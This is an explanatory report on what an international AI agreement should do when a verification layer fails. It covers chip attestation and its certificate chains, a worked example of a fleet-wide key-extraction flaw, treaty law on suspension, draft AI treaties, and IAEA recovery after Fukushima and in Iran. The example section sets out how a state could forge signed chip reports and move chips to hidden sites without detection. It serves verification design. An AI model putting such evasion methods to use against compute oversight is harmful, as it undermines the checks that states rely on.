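# What an AI agreement should do when part of its verification system is found broken

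## What a verification layer does and how it can fail everywhere at once

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a treaty or similar arrangement in which states accept rules on how companies and agencies within their borders develop and use the most powerful AI systems. The rules might cap the size of training runs, the long computations that build models from data. They might require safety tests before a model is widely used, or only oblige each state to report its largest runs to the others. Several research groups have published drafts, but no binding agreement of this kind is in force. One obstacle is that a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on loses ground and gains little safety. Each side will therefore want verification, meaning ways to check that the other is complying. Most proposals combine several verification methods because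 every known method has weaknesses, and the parties then need rules for what to do when one of them is found not to work.

### What the parties would check

Most proposals work by keeping track of AI chips. A large training run needs thousands of specialised processors, which are physical objects that few firms can make, whereas electricity has countless other uses and an algorithm fits on a disk. Each state would make a declaration, a formal statement of the large groups of chips it has and of the work it ran on them. The other parties would then check whether the declaration is true and whether it leaves anything out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break that job down roughly as follows:

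- **Declared training runs.** Did the state train the model it reported, with the code and data it reported, and does that model meet the rules? A state can lie here. It can also truthfully report a run that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices.
- **Undeclared use of known data centres.** Everyone knows about the building, but its chips may have done other large jobs on the side.
- **Hidden data centres.** The state may own large numbers of chips that appear in no declaration.

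A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever check it expects to beat, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. The scheme covers only large jobs, meaning those that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

Hidden data centres look hardest to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on chips already under monitoring than on finding the others. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA AI chip), but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, whose count the paper uses, had located the facilities of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. However, Epoch looked only for large sites, and it could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner.

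### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could carry out every check on its own. With two layers, every check can be done twice, and one layer can stand in for the other.

| Layer | What it sees | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data and models on each chip, from the inside | Needs unusually secure chips; makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture |
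| Network taps | Data passing between chips or between servers | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware; one tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it can keep only samples |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How hard the chips worked | Wide margins of error; showing what the work was takes re-running parts of it on trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Number and loyalty of the accomplices |
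| Interviews of staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | How well people lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever informants, intercepts and hacking turn up | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Only the on-chip layer measures the computation directly. The others infer it from outside, which is the main argument for building an agreement around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) advances network monitoring, but its method yields raw evidence of computer use, and someone still has to determine whether a declared run was genuine and permitted. The three staff-based layers need little new technology, but they depend on many people knowing about the work (the published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini), and they will weaken if AI takes over more of it.

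On-site inspection is not one of the six. Baker and colleagues list it as a supplement because inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give it more weight in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, arguing that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, since inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns unknown sites and the second known ones. The technical layers could take a long time to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

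### Attestation in four steps

On-chip verification relies on attestation, in which hardware devices supply what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "cryptographically signed evidence about their identity, configuration, and operating state". As with any digital signature, a private key, which should never leave its owner, produces the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

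1. **The key in the chip.** The maker places a private key in each chip at the factory. In the H100, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts, the manufacturing process fuses keys into the chip itself. Nobody is supposed to be able to read such a key out, and that includes the chip's owner.
2. **The signed report.** On request, the chip measures the software it is running and signs the result. The request contains a fresh random number, which the report must include, so that nobody can pass off last month's report as today's.
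3. **The certificate chain.** The party reading the report has never seen this particular chip's key, but it does know the maker's. The maker's top-level key signs a certificate for a second key, which signs for a third, and so on down to the device. NVIDIA documents such a chain for the switch trays in its systems: a root authority, an intermediate one, the facility that provisions the device, and at the bottom the device's own attestation key, whose private half stays in a security module.
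4. **The checker.** Software on the other side tests the signature and the chain, compares the measured software with known-good values, and asks whether the maker has withdrawn any certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* itemises the results, down to the expiry date and the reason for a withdrawal, and NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that returns the current status of a device's certificate.

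Companies already sell this, mostly so that customers can rent cloud chips without having to trust the cloud operator. Under a treaty, it would have to guard against the chips' owner, a state with its own laboratories and unlimited time alone with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the gap between the commercial product and one fit for that purpose as still substantial, though narrowing. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, which MIRI also published, says the designers of current chip security did not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. Anyone with that key can sign a report about software that never ran, without having the chip.

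### From one bad chip to all of them

Equipment often fails, but an ordinary fault affects only one device, such as a meter that drifts, a seal that breaks in transit, or a chip whose security module stops responding. Inspectors replace the device and doubt only what it reported. Random sampling handles such faults well because a fault in one chip is little evidence of faults in others.

A fleet-wide flaw is a defect present in every device of a type, making them all untrustworthy at once. Attestation is exposed to such flaws because of how the certificate chain distributes trust. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard architecture for attestation, explains that a checker typically trusts a manufacturer, and through it every device the manufacturer vouches for. The manufacturer may also vouch that only the hardware knows the private key. If a design error makes this false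 for one chip, it is false for the whole production line, and the checker will not notice because every signature still verifies. A checker can instead store the keys of individual devices it has examined. This narrows the trust but would not help much here, because an owner could extract the keys from those devices too. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", onto the vendor, its supply chain and its handling of keys.

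The damage can also spread to other layers. If chips use the same key to report their location, the location reports become unreliable along with the software reports. Re-running declared work may need chips of the same model in the trusted data centre, and Baker and colleagues warn that hidden defects in such chips could compromise the test. They call their six layers "largely independent", which leaves room for shared failures.

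### An invented example

Two invented states, State A and State B, have an agreement that requires each to declare every training run above a set threshold. All the figures about them are invented too. Each state has declared 40 data centres with a total of 10,000 racks of 72 chips, or 720,000 chips per state. Attestation is the main verification layer. Power meters at every site and visiting inspectors back it up. On day 0 it emerges that a chip's owner can extract its signing key. The flaw is 14 months old and affects every chip in both countries.

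The scale is plausible. An average site would hold 18,000 chips and draw about 18 megawatts if each chip used as much power as an H100, which is enough for satellites to spot. Each state's total would be under 4% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. If one chip in ten thousand had gone wrong by itself, State B would have 72 doubtful chips to ask about, enough to fill a single rack, instead of 720,000.

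The backup methods are weaker than they look. Power meters show roughly how much work the chips did, but not what the work was. Even a 1% margin of error, which would be very good, equals the output of 7,200 chips running around the clock, and a few months of that output is a large-scale job by Baker and colleagues' definition. Inspectors can count chips and look for tampering today, but they cannot see what the chips ran months ago.

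### Three kinds of damage

New reports lose their value first. From day 0, a correctly signed report from State A may come from the chip or from an ordinary computer holding the chip's key, and State B cannot tell which. The random number in the request does not prevent this, because a forger with the key can sign it too. The problem lasts until the states have new keys they trust or another layer strong enough to do the same job.

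Old reports lose their value as well, and repairing the chips does not restore it. If every chip reported once a day, State B holds about 300 million reports from State A covering the 14 months. It relied on them when they arrived, perhaps when deciding to hold back its own training runs. The reports may all be true, but they are no longer evidence that State A complied, an effect known as retroactive invalidation. Nuclear inspectors have a related problem when a camera stops recording. They lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them rely on an earlier measurement.

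The archive also can't show whether anyone used the flaw, because a forged report signed with a real key is identical to an honest one. State A could have hidden a training run behind reports of routine work. It could also have moved 5,000 chips from its declared sites to a hidden one, taking 125 from each site, while other machines kept signing reports as if they were those chips. Power use at the declared sites would have fallen by about 0.7%, which is within the meters' margin of error. If State A did neither, it has no way to prove that. Harack and colleagues count the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the basic difficulties of AI verification, and here both states bear that burden.

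New keys would fix the first problem but not the other two. If inspectors later found that State A had cheated, that would settle whether State A had used the flaw, but it would not make State B's old reports any more reliable.

### What the drafters have to settle

For ambiguous signs of a violation, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating by degrees, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary pauses and partial penalties. A broken layer fits that ladder badly. State B has no sign of a violation by State A. It has lost its means of seeing one, and State A is in the same position. What the two need is closer to what engineers call graceful degradation: the system carries on with less assurance after one part fails, by rules agreed in advance. In the example, the questions those rules have to cover would come up in roughly this order:

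1. Who must disclose the flaw, to whom, and how soon? An early warning to the other state also hands it a method of forging reports.
2. Who decides that the layer has failed? State A may insist that the attack is a laboratory trick which nobody could carry out on thousands of chips.
3. May either state start new training runs above the threshold in the meantime?
4. When do the keys go? Key revocation, a public notice that signatures from a given key no longer count, cuts off honest reports along with forged ones.
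5. How much extra inspection should each side accept, and for how long?
6. What do the 14 months of old reports still prove, and which side has to prove the rest?
7. If nobody can rescue the old record, how do the states establish a new baseline, the agreed starting inventory against which they check later changes?
8. When may a state suspend its obligations, and what prevents one from alleging a failure just to get out of them?

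## What treaty law and draft AI agreements provide when verification fails without fault

If the agreement between State A and State B has no rule for a broken layer, what each state may do on day 0 depends on general treaty law. Most of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. The United Nations lists 119 parties to the Convention. The United States has never ratified it, but courts apply the relevant articles as customary law, which also covers states that are not parties.

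State B has to declare its own large training runs, but it can no longer tell whether State A declares all of its runs. State B would probably like to stop declaring until it can check again, without ending the agreement. Lawyers call this suspension, and under the Convention's default rules, State B almost certainly cannot do it alone.

### Two river disputes

No court seems to have ruled on a treaty whose verification system failed through no party's fault. The best guides are two river disputes in which a state stopped performing a treaty and gave several reasons.

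In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube together. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental danger, and in May 1992 it declared the treaty at an end. Czechoslovakia had meanwhile begun a substitute project on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted the river. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected every ground Hungary gave and held that the treaty was still in force and that the diversion was unlawful.

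The other dispute, over the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, is still running. On 24 April 2025, two days after gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, India wrote to Pakistan that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance with immediate effect". The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) reprints the letter, which cites population change, the need for clean energy, cross-border terrorism and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. Pakistan replied that "abeyance" is not a term of international law. Arab News' *Arbitration court says has jurisdiction in Pakistan’s Indus waters case against India* reports that the arbitrators held that June that neither state could suspend, on its own, a dispute settlement already under way.

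The Court of Arbitration took longer to decide whether India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty as a whole. It held a three-day hearing that ended on 28 April 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026), and ruled on 31 August that the treaty remains fully in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) explains the reasoning ground by ground. India took no part in the proceedings, calls the court illegally constituted, and says its decision to hold the treaty in abeyance stands.

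### Breach, impossibility and changed circumstances

Under Article 60 of the Convention, a material breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. On day 0 there has been neither, as far as anyone knows. State A's chips still send the signed reports the agreement requires, but the reports no longer prove anything. State B may suspect that State A forged some of them, but suspecting or expecting a breach is not enough. Hungary declared its treaty with Czechoslovakia over because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the Danube. The judges found that Hungary had acted too early, because the breach came only with the diversion itself, five months later.

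Careless wording could turn a verification failure that is nobody's fault into a treaty breach. Suppose each state promises that its chips' reports will be trustworthy, instead of promising only to install and maintain specified equipment. Because a state can break a treaty without meaning to, a fleet-wide flaw would then put both states in violation of an essential provision on the same day. Each could suspend the treaty against the other although neither had cheated. The problem would be bigger with many parties, because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets every other party suspend a treaty if one party's material breach radically changes the position of all of them, a rule that fits arms control well.

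A material breach must also be a breach of the treaty in question. The Indus arbitrators held that even if India's allegation of terrorism were true, the terrorism would not be a material breach of a treaty about the use of rivers. Suppose State A's intelligence service had known about the chip flaw for a year and had not disclosed it. Unless the agreement required states to disclose such flaws, State B would have to argue that State A had breached the general obligation to perform treaties in good faith.

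Under Article 61, a state may end a treaty that has become impossible to perform because of the "permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable for the execution" of it, and may suspend the treaty if the impossibility is temporary. Textbook examples are an island that sinks or a river that dries up. In the invented case, every chip is still there, and State B can declare its runs as easily as before. State B could reply that the missing object is the verification regime. Hungary made a similar argument, that the object of its treaty had been a jointly run, environmentally sound investment, and that this had disappeared. The judges left open whether a legal regime can count as an "object". They found that this one had not definitively ceased to exist in any case, because the treaty gave the parties the means to renegotiate it. A court would probably reject the argument for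 the same reason if an AI agreement had an ordinary amendment procedure. Iran's claim in 2026 that nuclear safeguards had become impracticable resembles this argument.

The argument is stronger if it is limited to the duty to deliver trustworthy reports, which is temporarily impossible to perform because the chips cannot produce them. Article 44 lets a state invoke such a ground against particular clauses if they are separable from the rest of the treaty, they were not an essential basis of the other side's consent, and continuing to perform the rest would not be unjust. Even if State A met these conditions, it would be excused only from sending reports. State B would still have to declare its training runs, the duty it wanted relief from.

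Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, looks the most promising, and states invoke it most often. A state must meet all three of its conditions, which Finke (2026) quotes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

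State B has a good case on consent, since it would hardly have signed without a way to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit in its draft preamble, where the parties recognise that the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". But State B's claim fails on the other two conditions. Engineers have warned about hardware flaws for years, and the two states evidently expected that their attestation layer might fail, since they backed it up with power meters and inspectors. State B's obligations have not grown either. Declaring a training run takes the same effort on day 1 as it did the day before the news, and only State B's confidence in State A has changed.

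Courts have rejected stronger claims than this. Hungary cited political upheaval, falling profitability, new environmental knowledge and new environmental law. The judges found that these developments were not completely unforeseen and that the circumstances of 1977 had not been an essential basis of consent. India's grounds included population growth, energy needs, advances in dam technology and climate change. The arbitrators found that each was foreseeable, not central to consent, or too small in its effect on India's obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet Article 62 in an AI agreement, but suggests that one likely scenario is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That would hurt State B more than a broken verification layer would, but it is hard to call a scenario unforeseen once it has been published.

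State B also cannot rely on necessity or countermeasures, two excuses from outside the Convention. Necessity can excuse a state from performing for a while. The judges in the Danube case accepted that a treaty may be dormant during a genuine necessity and that the duty to comply revives afterwards, which is roughly what State B wants. But they required a grave and imminent peril, and Hungary could show only an uncertain one. State A's possible use of the flaw is uncertain in the same way. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that a state takes to push another back into compliance, and it requires an earlier wrong by the other state. The Indus arbitrators also objected that India's abeyance would prevent performance from resuming and would disable the treaty's process for settling disputes. The same objections would apply to any badly designed suspension.

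### Consent, notice and what continues

The simple option is suspension under Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which parties may use at any time if all of them consent, or whenever the treaty's own provisions allow it. If State A and State B have lost the same ability to verify each other's compliance, they might well agree within days on what to do.

In the invented example both states lose equally, but a real flaw could affect one more than the other. Suppose State A runs chips of its own design, State B runs chips designed by someone else, and only State A's chips have the flaw. State A can still monitor State B's chips, but State B can no longer monitor State A's. State A then gains from delay, and the consent requirement gives it a veto. State B can only try to persuade a tribunal on one of the grounds above.

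A state that claims one of those grounds must follow Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing, giving its reasons and the step it proposes, and then wait at least three months except in cases of "special urgency", which the Convention does not define. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means. Hungary gave six days' notice, and the judges called its termination premature.

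Three months is a long time in AI training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a computation), and they rate an H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP per second. An average site in the example has 18,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would reach the limit in under 16 hours at that speed, or perhaps two days at the efficiency of a real run. At the slower pace, three months would be enough for about 45 such runs in a row, or one run about 45 times the limit. "Special urgency" presumably covers this, but State B would not learn whether a court agreed until long afterwards. In the Indus case, the answer took sixteen months.

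During a suspension, Article 72 frees both states from the suspended duties towards each other, leaves their other legal relations in place, and requires them to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct resumption. This clearly bars State A from wiping its power logs or scattering its chips among undeclared buildings, because State B could then never re-establish a count. A training run during the suspension is a harder case, because it leaves the inspectors' equipment alone but produces a model that State A will still have when the duties resume. The Indus arbitrators faced a physical version of this problem. They barred India from concreting two parts of the Ratle hydroelectric plant above certain levels until 90 days after a neutral expert's decision, which they expect in July 2027, partly because reinforced concrete is hard to remove.

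### What the draft agreements offer

Drafters of an AI agreement can replace nearly all of these defaults. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the most detailed. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any run above 10^22. A technical body under a Director-General would do the monitoring. The two governments would make up the initial Executive Council, and each would have a veto.

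Article III of the draft contains a fast track. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If a verification layer breaks, the Director-General could lower the training limits on day 0, which reduces what each side may lawfully do while nobody can see it. But the fast track doesn't cover replacing the failed method, because that would be a change to "safeguard protocols", which the technical body proposes by the ordinary route and either government can block.

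Article IV adds two safeguards. The technical body can order a pause when monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour in a model, but this does not help when the monitoring itself has failed. Every run above 10^22 FLOP also needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may withhold it. This is the better fallback because it does not depend on chip signatures. However, it covers only declared runs, and the main danger in a forged report is an undeclared run.

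Other parts of the same draft make the consequences of a verification failure worse. Its definitions create a presumption that any unauthorised AI development over the limits aims at superintelligence. Parties commit to a dispute process under Article XI to minimise unnecessary "protective actions" under Article XII, and the enforcement tools in the accompanying overview include disrupting a superintelligence project. While verification works, a state under suspicion can answer with evidence. After a fleet-wide flaw, its evidence is worthless, but the presumption and the provisions for protective actions remain in force. The draft also restricts research that would endanger verification. On a careless reading, that restriction would cover security researchers who look for flaws in the chips, so it needs an exception for them.

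*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thirty-day fast track but a very different Council. It has fifteen member states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, they decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep an emergency change in force after the thirty days, whereas a single refusal ends it in the two-government version. The majority rule is sturdier, but Washington and Beijing are less likely to accept it, since either could be outvoted about its own data centres.

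*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers much less. Under it, parties with a dispute consult each other and seek a peaceful settlement, and a state may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". A fleet-wide flaw would plausibly qualify, especially since the withdrawing state makes that judgement itself. State B could therefore either stay in without being able to verify compliance or leave permanently after six months.

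Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outside state has just acquired enough chips to match the members and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. This reasoning does not carry over to a broken verification layer, because State A already has its data centres. The relevant period is instead the length of a training run.

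### A purpose-written suspension clause

Nothing in the Convention prevents the parties from writing something better suited to the case. Article 57 defers to the treaty's own terms, and Articles 44 and 72 also give way where a treaty provides otherwise. In outline, and with illustrative figures, a clause might run like this:

1. If the joint commission (the parties' standing body of experts and diplomats) finds that a layer can no longer support the checks which an annex assigns to it, the duties that the annex ties to that layer are in suspense from that day.
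2. If the commission has not decided within 14 days of a party's notice, that party may suspend the same duties for 30 days, once for each flaw.
3. All other duties continue, including declarations, access for inspectors, preservation of records and settlement of disputes.
4. A duty to rely on the layer returns when the commission certifies a repair or a substitute. Any other suspended duty returns on that date or after 90 days, whichever is earlier.
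5. Duties return without a further decision by anyone.

The trigger depends on the state of the equipment, not on anyone's conduct, so State B can invoke it without accusing State A of anything. How precisely to word it is a trade-off. Finke notes that the easier a condition for relaxing an agreement is to verify, the less accurately it tends to track the underlying risk, and the same is true of this trigger. "Somebody has publicly extracted a key from a chip of this type" is easy to confirm, but it might be met by a laboratory attack that nobody could repeat on thousands of chips. "Can no longer support the checks" is closer to what matters but leaves far more room for dispute.

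Scope is the hardest part to negotiate, because "depends on the layer" has two meanings. Some duties depend on it technically. If the agreement obliges State B to accept a valid signature as sufficient proof and ask for nothing more, the flaw makes that duty senseless, and lifting it lets State B demand other evidence. Other duties, such as declaring training runs or respecting a cap in an agreement that has one, depend on the layer only politically, because State B accepted them on the basis that it could watch State A. A clause that lifts these duties too gives State B what it wanted on day 0, and gives State A the same freedom with nobody watching. Lifting only the technically dependent duties seems clearly better as a default. There is some precedent for this separation. When Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, it said it would still respect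 the treaty's limits.

Point 4 splits the time limit for the same reason. If every duty resumed after 90 days, State B would have to accept signatures that anyone with the key could forge, but if every duty waited for a repair, a state that preferred not to resume its duties could delay the repair. The drawback is that if the layer is still broken on day 90, a state must resume its other duties with less assurance than it bargained for, agree to an extension, or use the withdrawal clause.

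The strongest reason to include such a clause is that tribunals treat a treaty's silence as a refusal. The Indus arbitrators found that the treaty's text let neither party suspend it alone, then rejected every ground outside the text. A state that has no small lawful step available may take an unlawful one, or may take a larger lawful step such as withdrawal. Finke argues more generally that a state with too little room for manoeuvre inside an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. A clause with set limits may also make it easier to admit a flaw, because everyone knows in advance what will follow.

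However, any exit invites misuse, because a state that wants to escape its duties for a while has a motive to allege a failure. The annex would also be slow to negotiate, since several methods often support one check and the parties would have to agree how much each contributes. Finally, the clause would weaken other grounds for exit. If the treaty says that a layer may fail, no party can call the failure unforeseen under Article 62, and the Danube judges treated a built-in means of adjustment as evidence that the treaty could go on. This is a serious objection for a state that mainly fears being trapped, but Article 62 was never likely to help that state, so the objection loses much of its force.

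A clause cannot force a state to comply. India has continued its abeyance after losing on every ground, and no one will enforce the ruling against it. But a tribunal's ruling or a clear clause can settle for all the other parties which state is breaking the agreement. That would help a good deal in a dispute over a broken verification layer, because the technical evidence will not show which state that is.

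## How nuclear inspectors recover after cameras, seals or access are lost

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its seals break and its cameras stop working even in ordinary years, so it has a routine for repairing gaps in its records. The routine could not repair two losses, which followed a reactor accident in Japan and air strikes in Iran. State A and State B could copy much of the routine, but its last and strongest step, measuring everything again, works for uranium and not for most of what a chip does.

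### Measure once, then watch

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspections called safeguards. Each state reports how much nuclear material it holds in each part of each plant. Inspectors check these reports by taking the opening stock, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what is physically there.

Measuring every item on every visit would be slow, and with spent reactor fuel it would be dangerous. Inspectors therefore measure an item once, put a seal on it or point a camera at it, and rely on the earlier measurement as long as nothing breaks continuity of knowledge. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists other uses for seals and cameras, such as protecting the agency's own equipment and "freezing" material that nobody has measured yet.

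A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not keep them out. It is typically a loop of wire or fibre-optic cable that a person has to break or visibly disturb to open the container. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and unique markings. Active seals have a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and protects the log with cryptography. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the attachment, since a thief could cut through the back of the box and leave the seal intact. Attestation has the same weakness. Somebody has found a way into the chip that leaves the signature on State A's reports intact.

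### When a seal or camera fails

The agency's response to a failure runs roughly like this:

1. **Notice.** The state tells the agency "by the fastest means available" if it has broken a seal by accident or in an emergency, or expects to have to. It must also file a special report if the surveillance arrangements change unexpectedly.
2. **No verdict yet.** Inspectors treat the result as inconclusive, because a broken seal does not necessarily mean that anyone removed material.
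3. **The second device.** If a camera covered the same container throughout and recorded nobody opening it, the earlier measurement can stand.
4. **Re-measurement.** If nothing covered the gap, inspectors measure a sample of the material again, or all of it if the doubt is serious. For the agency, this is what finally settles the matter.

Measuring the material again works because theft leaves a lasting shortage. If a container held 100 kilograms of uranium in March and still holds 100 kilograms in September, it hardly matters that the camera was off in June. A thief might substitute other material, so inspectors check the composition as well as the weight.

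Some material, such as spent fuel inside a heavy storage cask, is very hard to measure again. The agency normally uses two devices together on such material, which makes it less likely that inspectors will have to re-measure it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 1,000 casks and each device has a 2% chance of failing in a year. With one device per cask, inspectors would have to deal with about 20 doubtful casks a year. With two devices that fail independently, both would fail on the same cask only about once every two and a half years.

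That result holds only if the two devices fail independently. If both run off the same power supply, one power cut can disable them both. Two seals of the same model are little better than one against someone who has learned to open that model, and all 1,000 casks are then in doubt at once. A mechanical seal and a camera make a better pair because a trick that defeats one doesn't work on the other. By this standard, a chip's software reports and its location reports count as one device if the same key signs both, while software reports and a mechanical seal on the rack count as two.

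### When experts attack the seals

Seals can share flaws too, since a technique that opens one copy undetected will usually open every copy. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 kinds of seal, from cheap cargo tags to expensive electronic ones, and reported that it could defeat all of them quickly with simple tools. Expensive seals did not reliably do better. But the team also found that an inspector who knows what a particular attack looks like can often spot it, so training and small changes in procedure help a good deal.

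These were laboratory tests by skilled people who had spare seals to practise on. They are not evidence that anyone has fooled the IAEA in a working plant, where an attacker might also have to get past a camera. Still, the results are bad enough that no inspectorate should base a conclusion on a seal alone.

The IAEA has kept using seals and tests them before they go into service. Its process for authorising equipment now includes a vulnerability assessment by its own staff or outside experts. If somebody later compromises a security-critical component of a device, the agency can no longer authenticate the device's output and cannot use it to draw conclusions. In the invented case, this rule would exclude every signed report from day 0 onwards. The agency's glossary does not specify how far back the exclusion should reach, which matters a great deal when the flaw is 14 months old.

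The agency can be this strict because it can measure the nuclear material again, even if discarding a year of seal data means a lot of measuring. State B, by contrast, would be discarding its only direct evidence of what State A's chips did.

### Fukushima: a loss that was nobody's violation

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Japan had declared this fuel and had broken no safeguards rule. But inspectors could no longer count the fuel assemblies, which had melted into the surrounding steel and concrete in places too radioactive for anyone to enter. The plant's operator did not retrieve a sample of the debris until November 2024, and that sample weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

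Like the suspension clause outlined earlier, the agency's rules let inspectors record a loss of monitoring without accusing anyone. The agency's examples of possible anomalies include being unable to meet a safeguards objective in a state "regardless of the reason".

Japan and the agency treated the fuel that people could reach separately from the fuel they could not. Inspectors verified the accessible spent fuel again, including fuel that the operator moved out of a damaged building. Around the melted reactors, they relied on cameras and radiation monitors, backed by extra visits, to detect any material leaving. If none has left, the material that was inside before the accident is still there. The agency has continued to report that Japan's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

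Watching the exits suited this case unusually well because Japan cooperated, and removing tonnes of intensely radioactive debris would have required heavy machinery and been hard to hide. A data centre is much harder to monitor this way. Inspectors could notice trucks taking away racks of chips, but the valuable product of a secret training run is a file, which can be sent over a network or carried out on a small drive.

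### Iran, 2021 to 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors lost confidence in Iran in stages. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Two days earlier, it had reached a temporary understanding with the agency that cameras would keep running at certain sites but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and erase them if not.

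The understanding gave the agency no current information, but it preserved the chance of filling the gap later, which was worth having while negotiations continued. However, it left the recordings with the party under inspection. Authentication makes recordings hard to forge but does not stop their owner from deleting them. The understanding also did not guarantee that the cameras would keep working. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, warned its Board of Governors that Iran's failure to grant access to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge, according to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation.

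In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 of the cameras, so they made no new recordings that could be released later. The effect was still visible in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* of 27 February 2026. The agency could not give a figure for Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because it had had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and test them.

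But the agency had not lost track of the uranium. Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants, almost daily according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 13 June 2025 the agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to the 90% typical of weapons, at 440.9 kilograms, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency lost its knowledge of the machines when it lost the workshop cameras, but it could still track the material through separate inspections, which is an example of graceful degradation.

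That same day Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Seals, cameras and visits had different technical weaknesses, but all needed safe access and the host's consent, so the agency lost them together. Most layers proposed for AI, including power meters, network taps and inspectors, also need State A to let someone in, whereas satellites and national intelligence do not.

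The agency proposed that Iran first report what enriched uranium it had and update the design information for the damaged plants. The two sides would then agree on how inspectors could reach those plants safely, and the inspectors would check the report. The agency aims to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so by the end of July 2025 it was already telling Iran that the check was overdue.

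An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 set out procedures along these lines, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the facilities hit in the attacks. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing. The agency had never seen the plant and did not know precisely where it was, so it had no earlier measurements to go back to.

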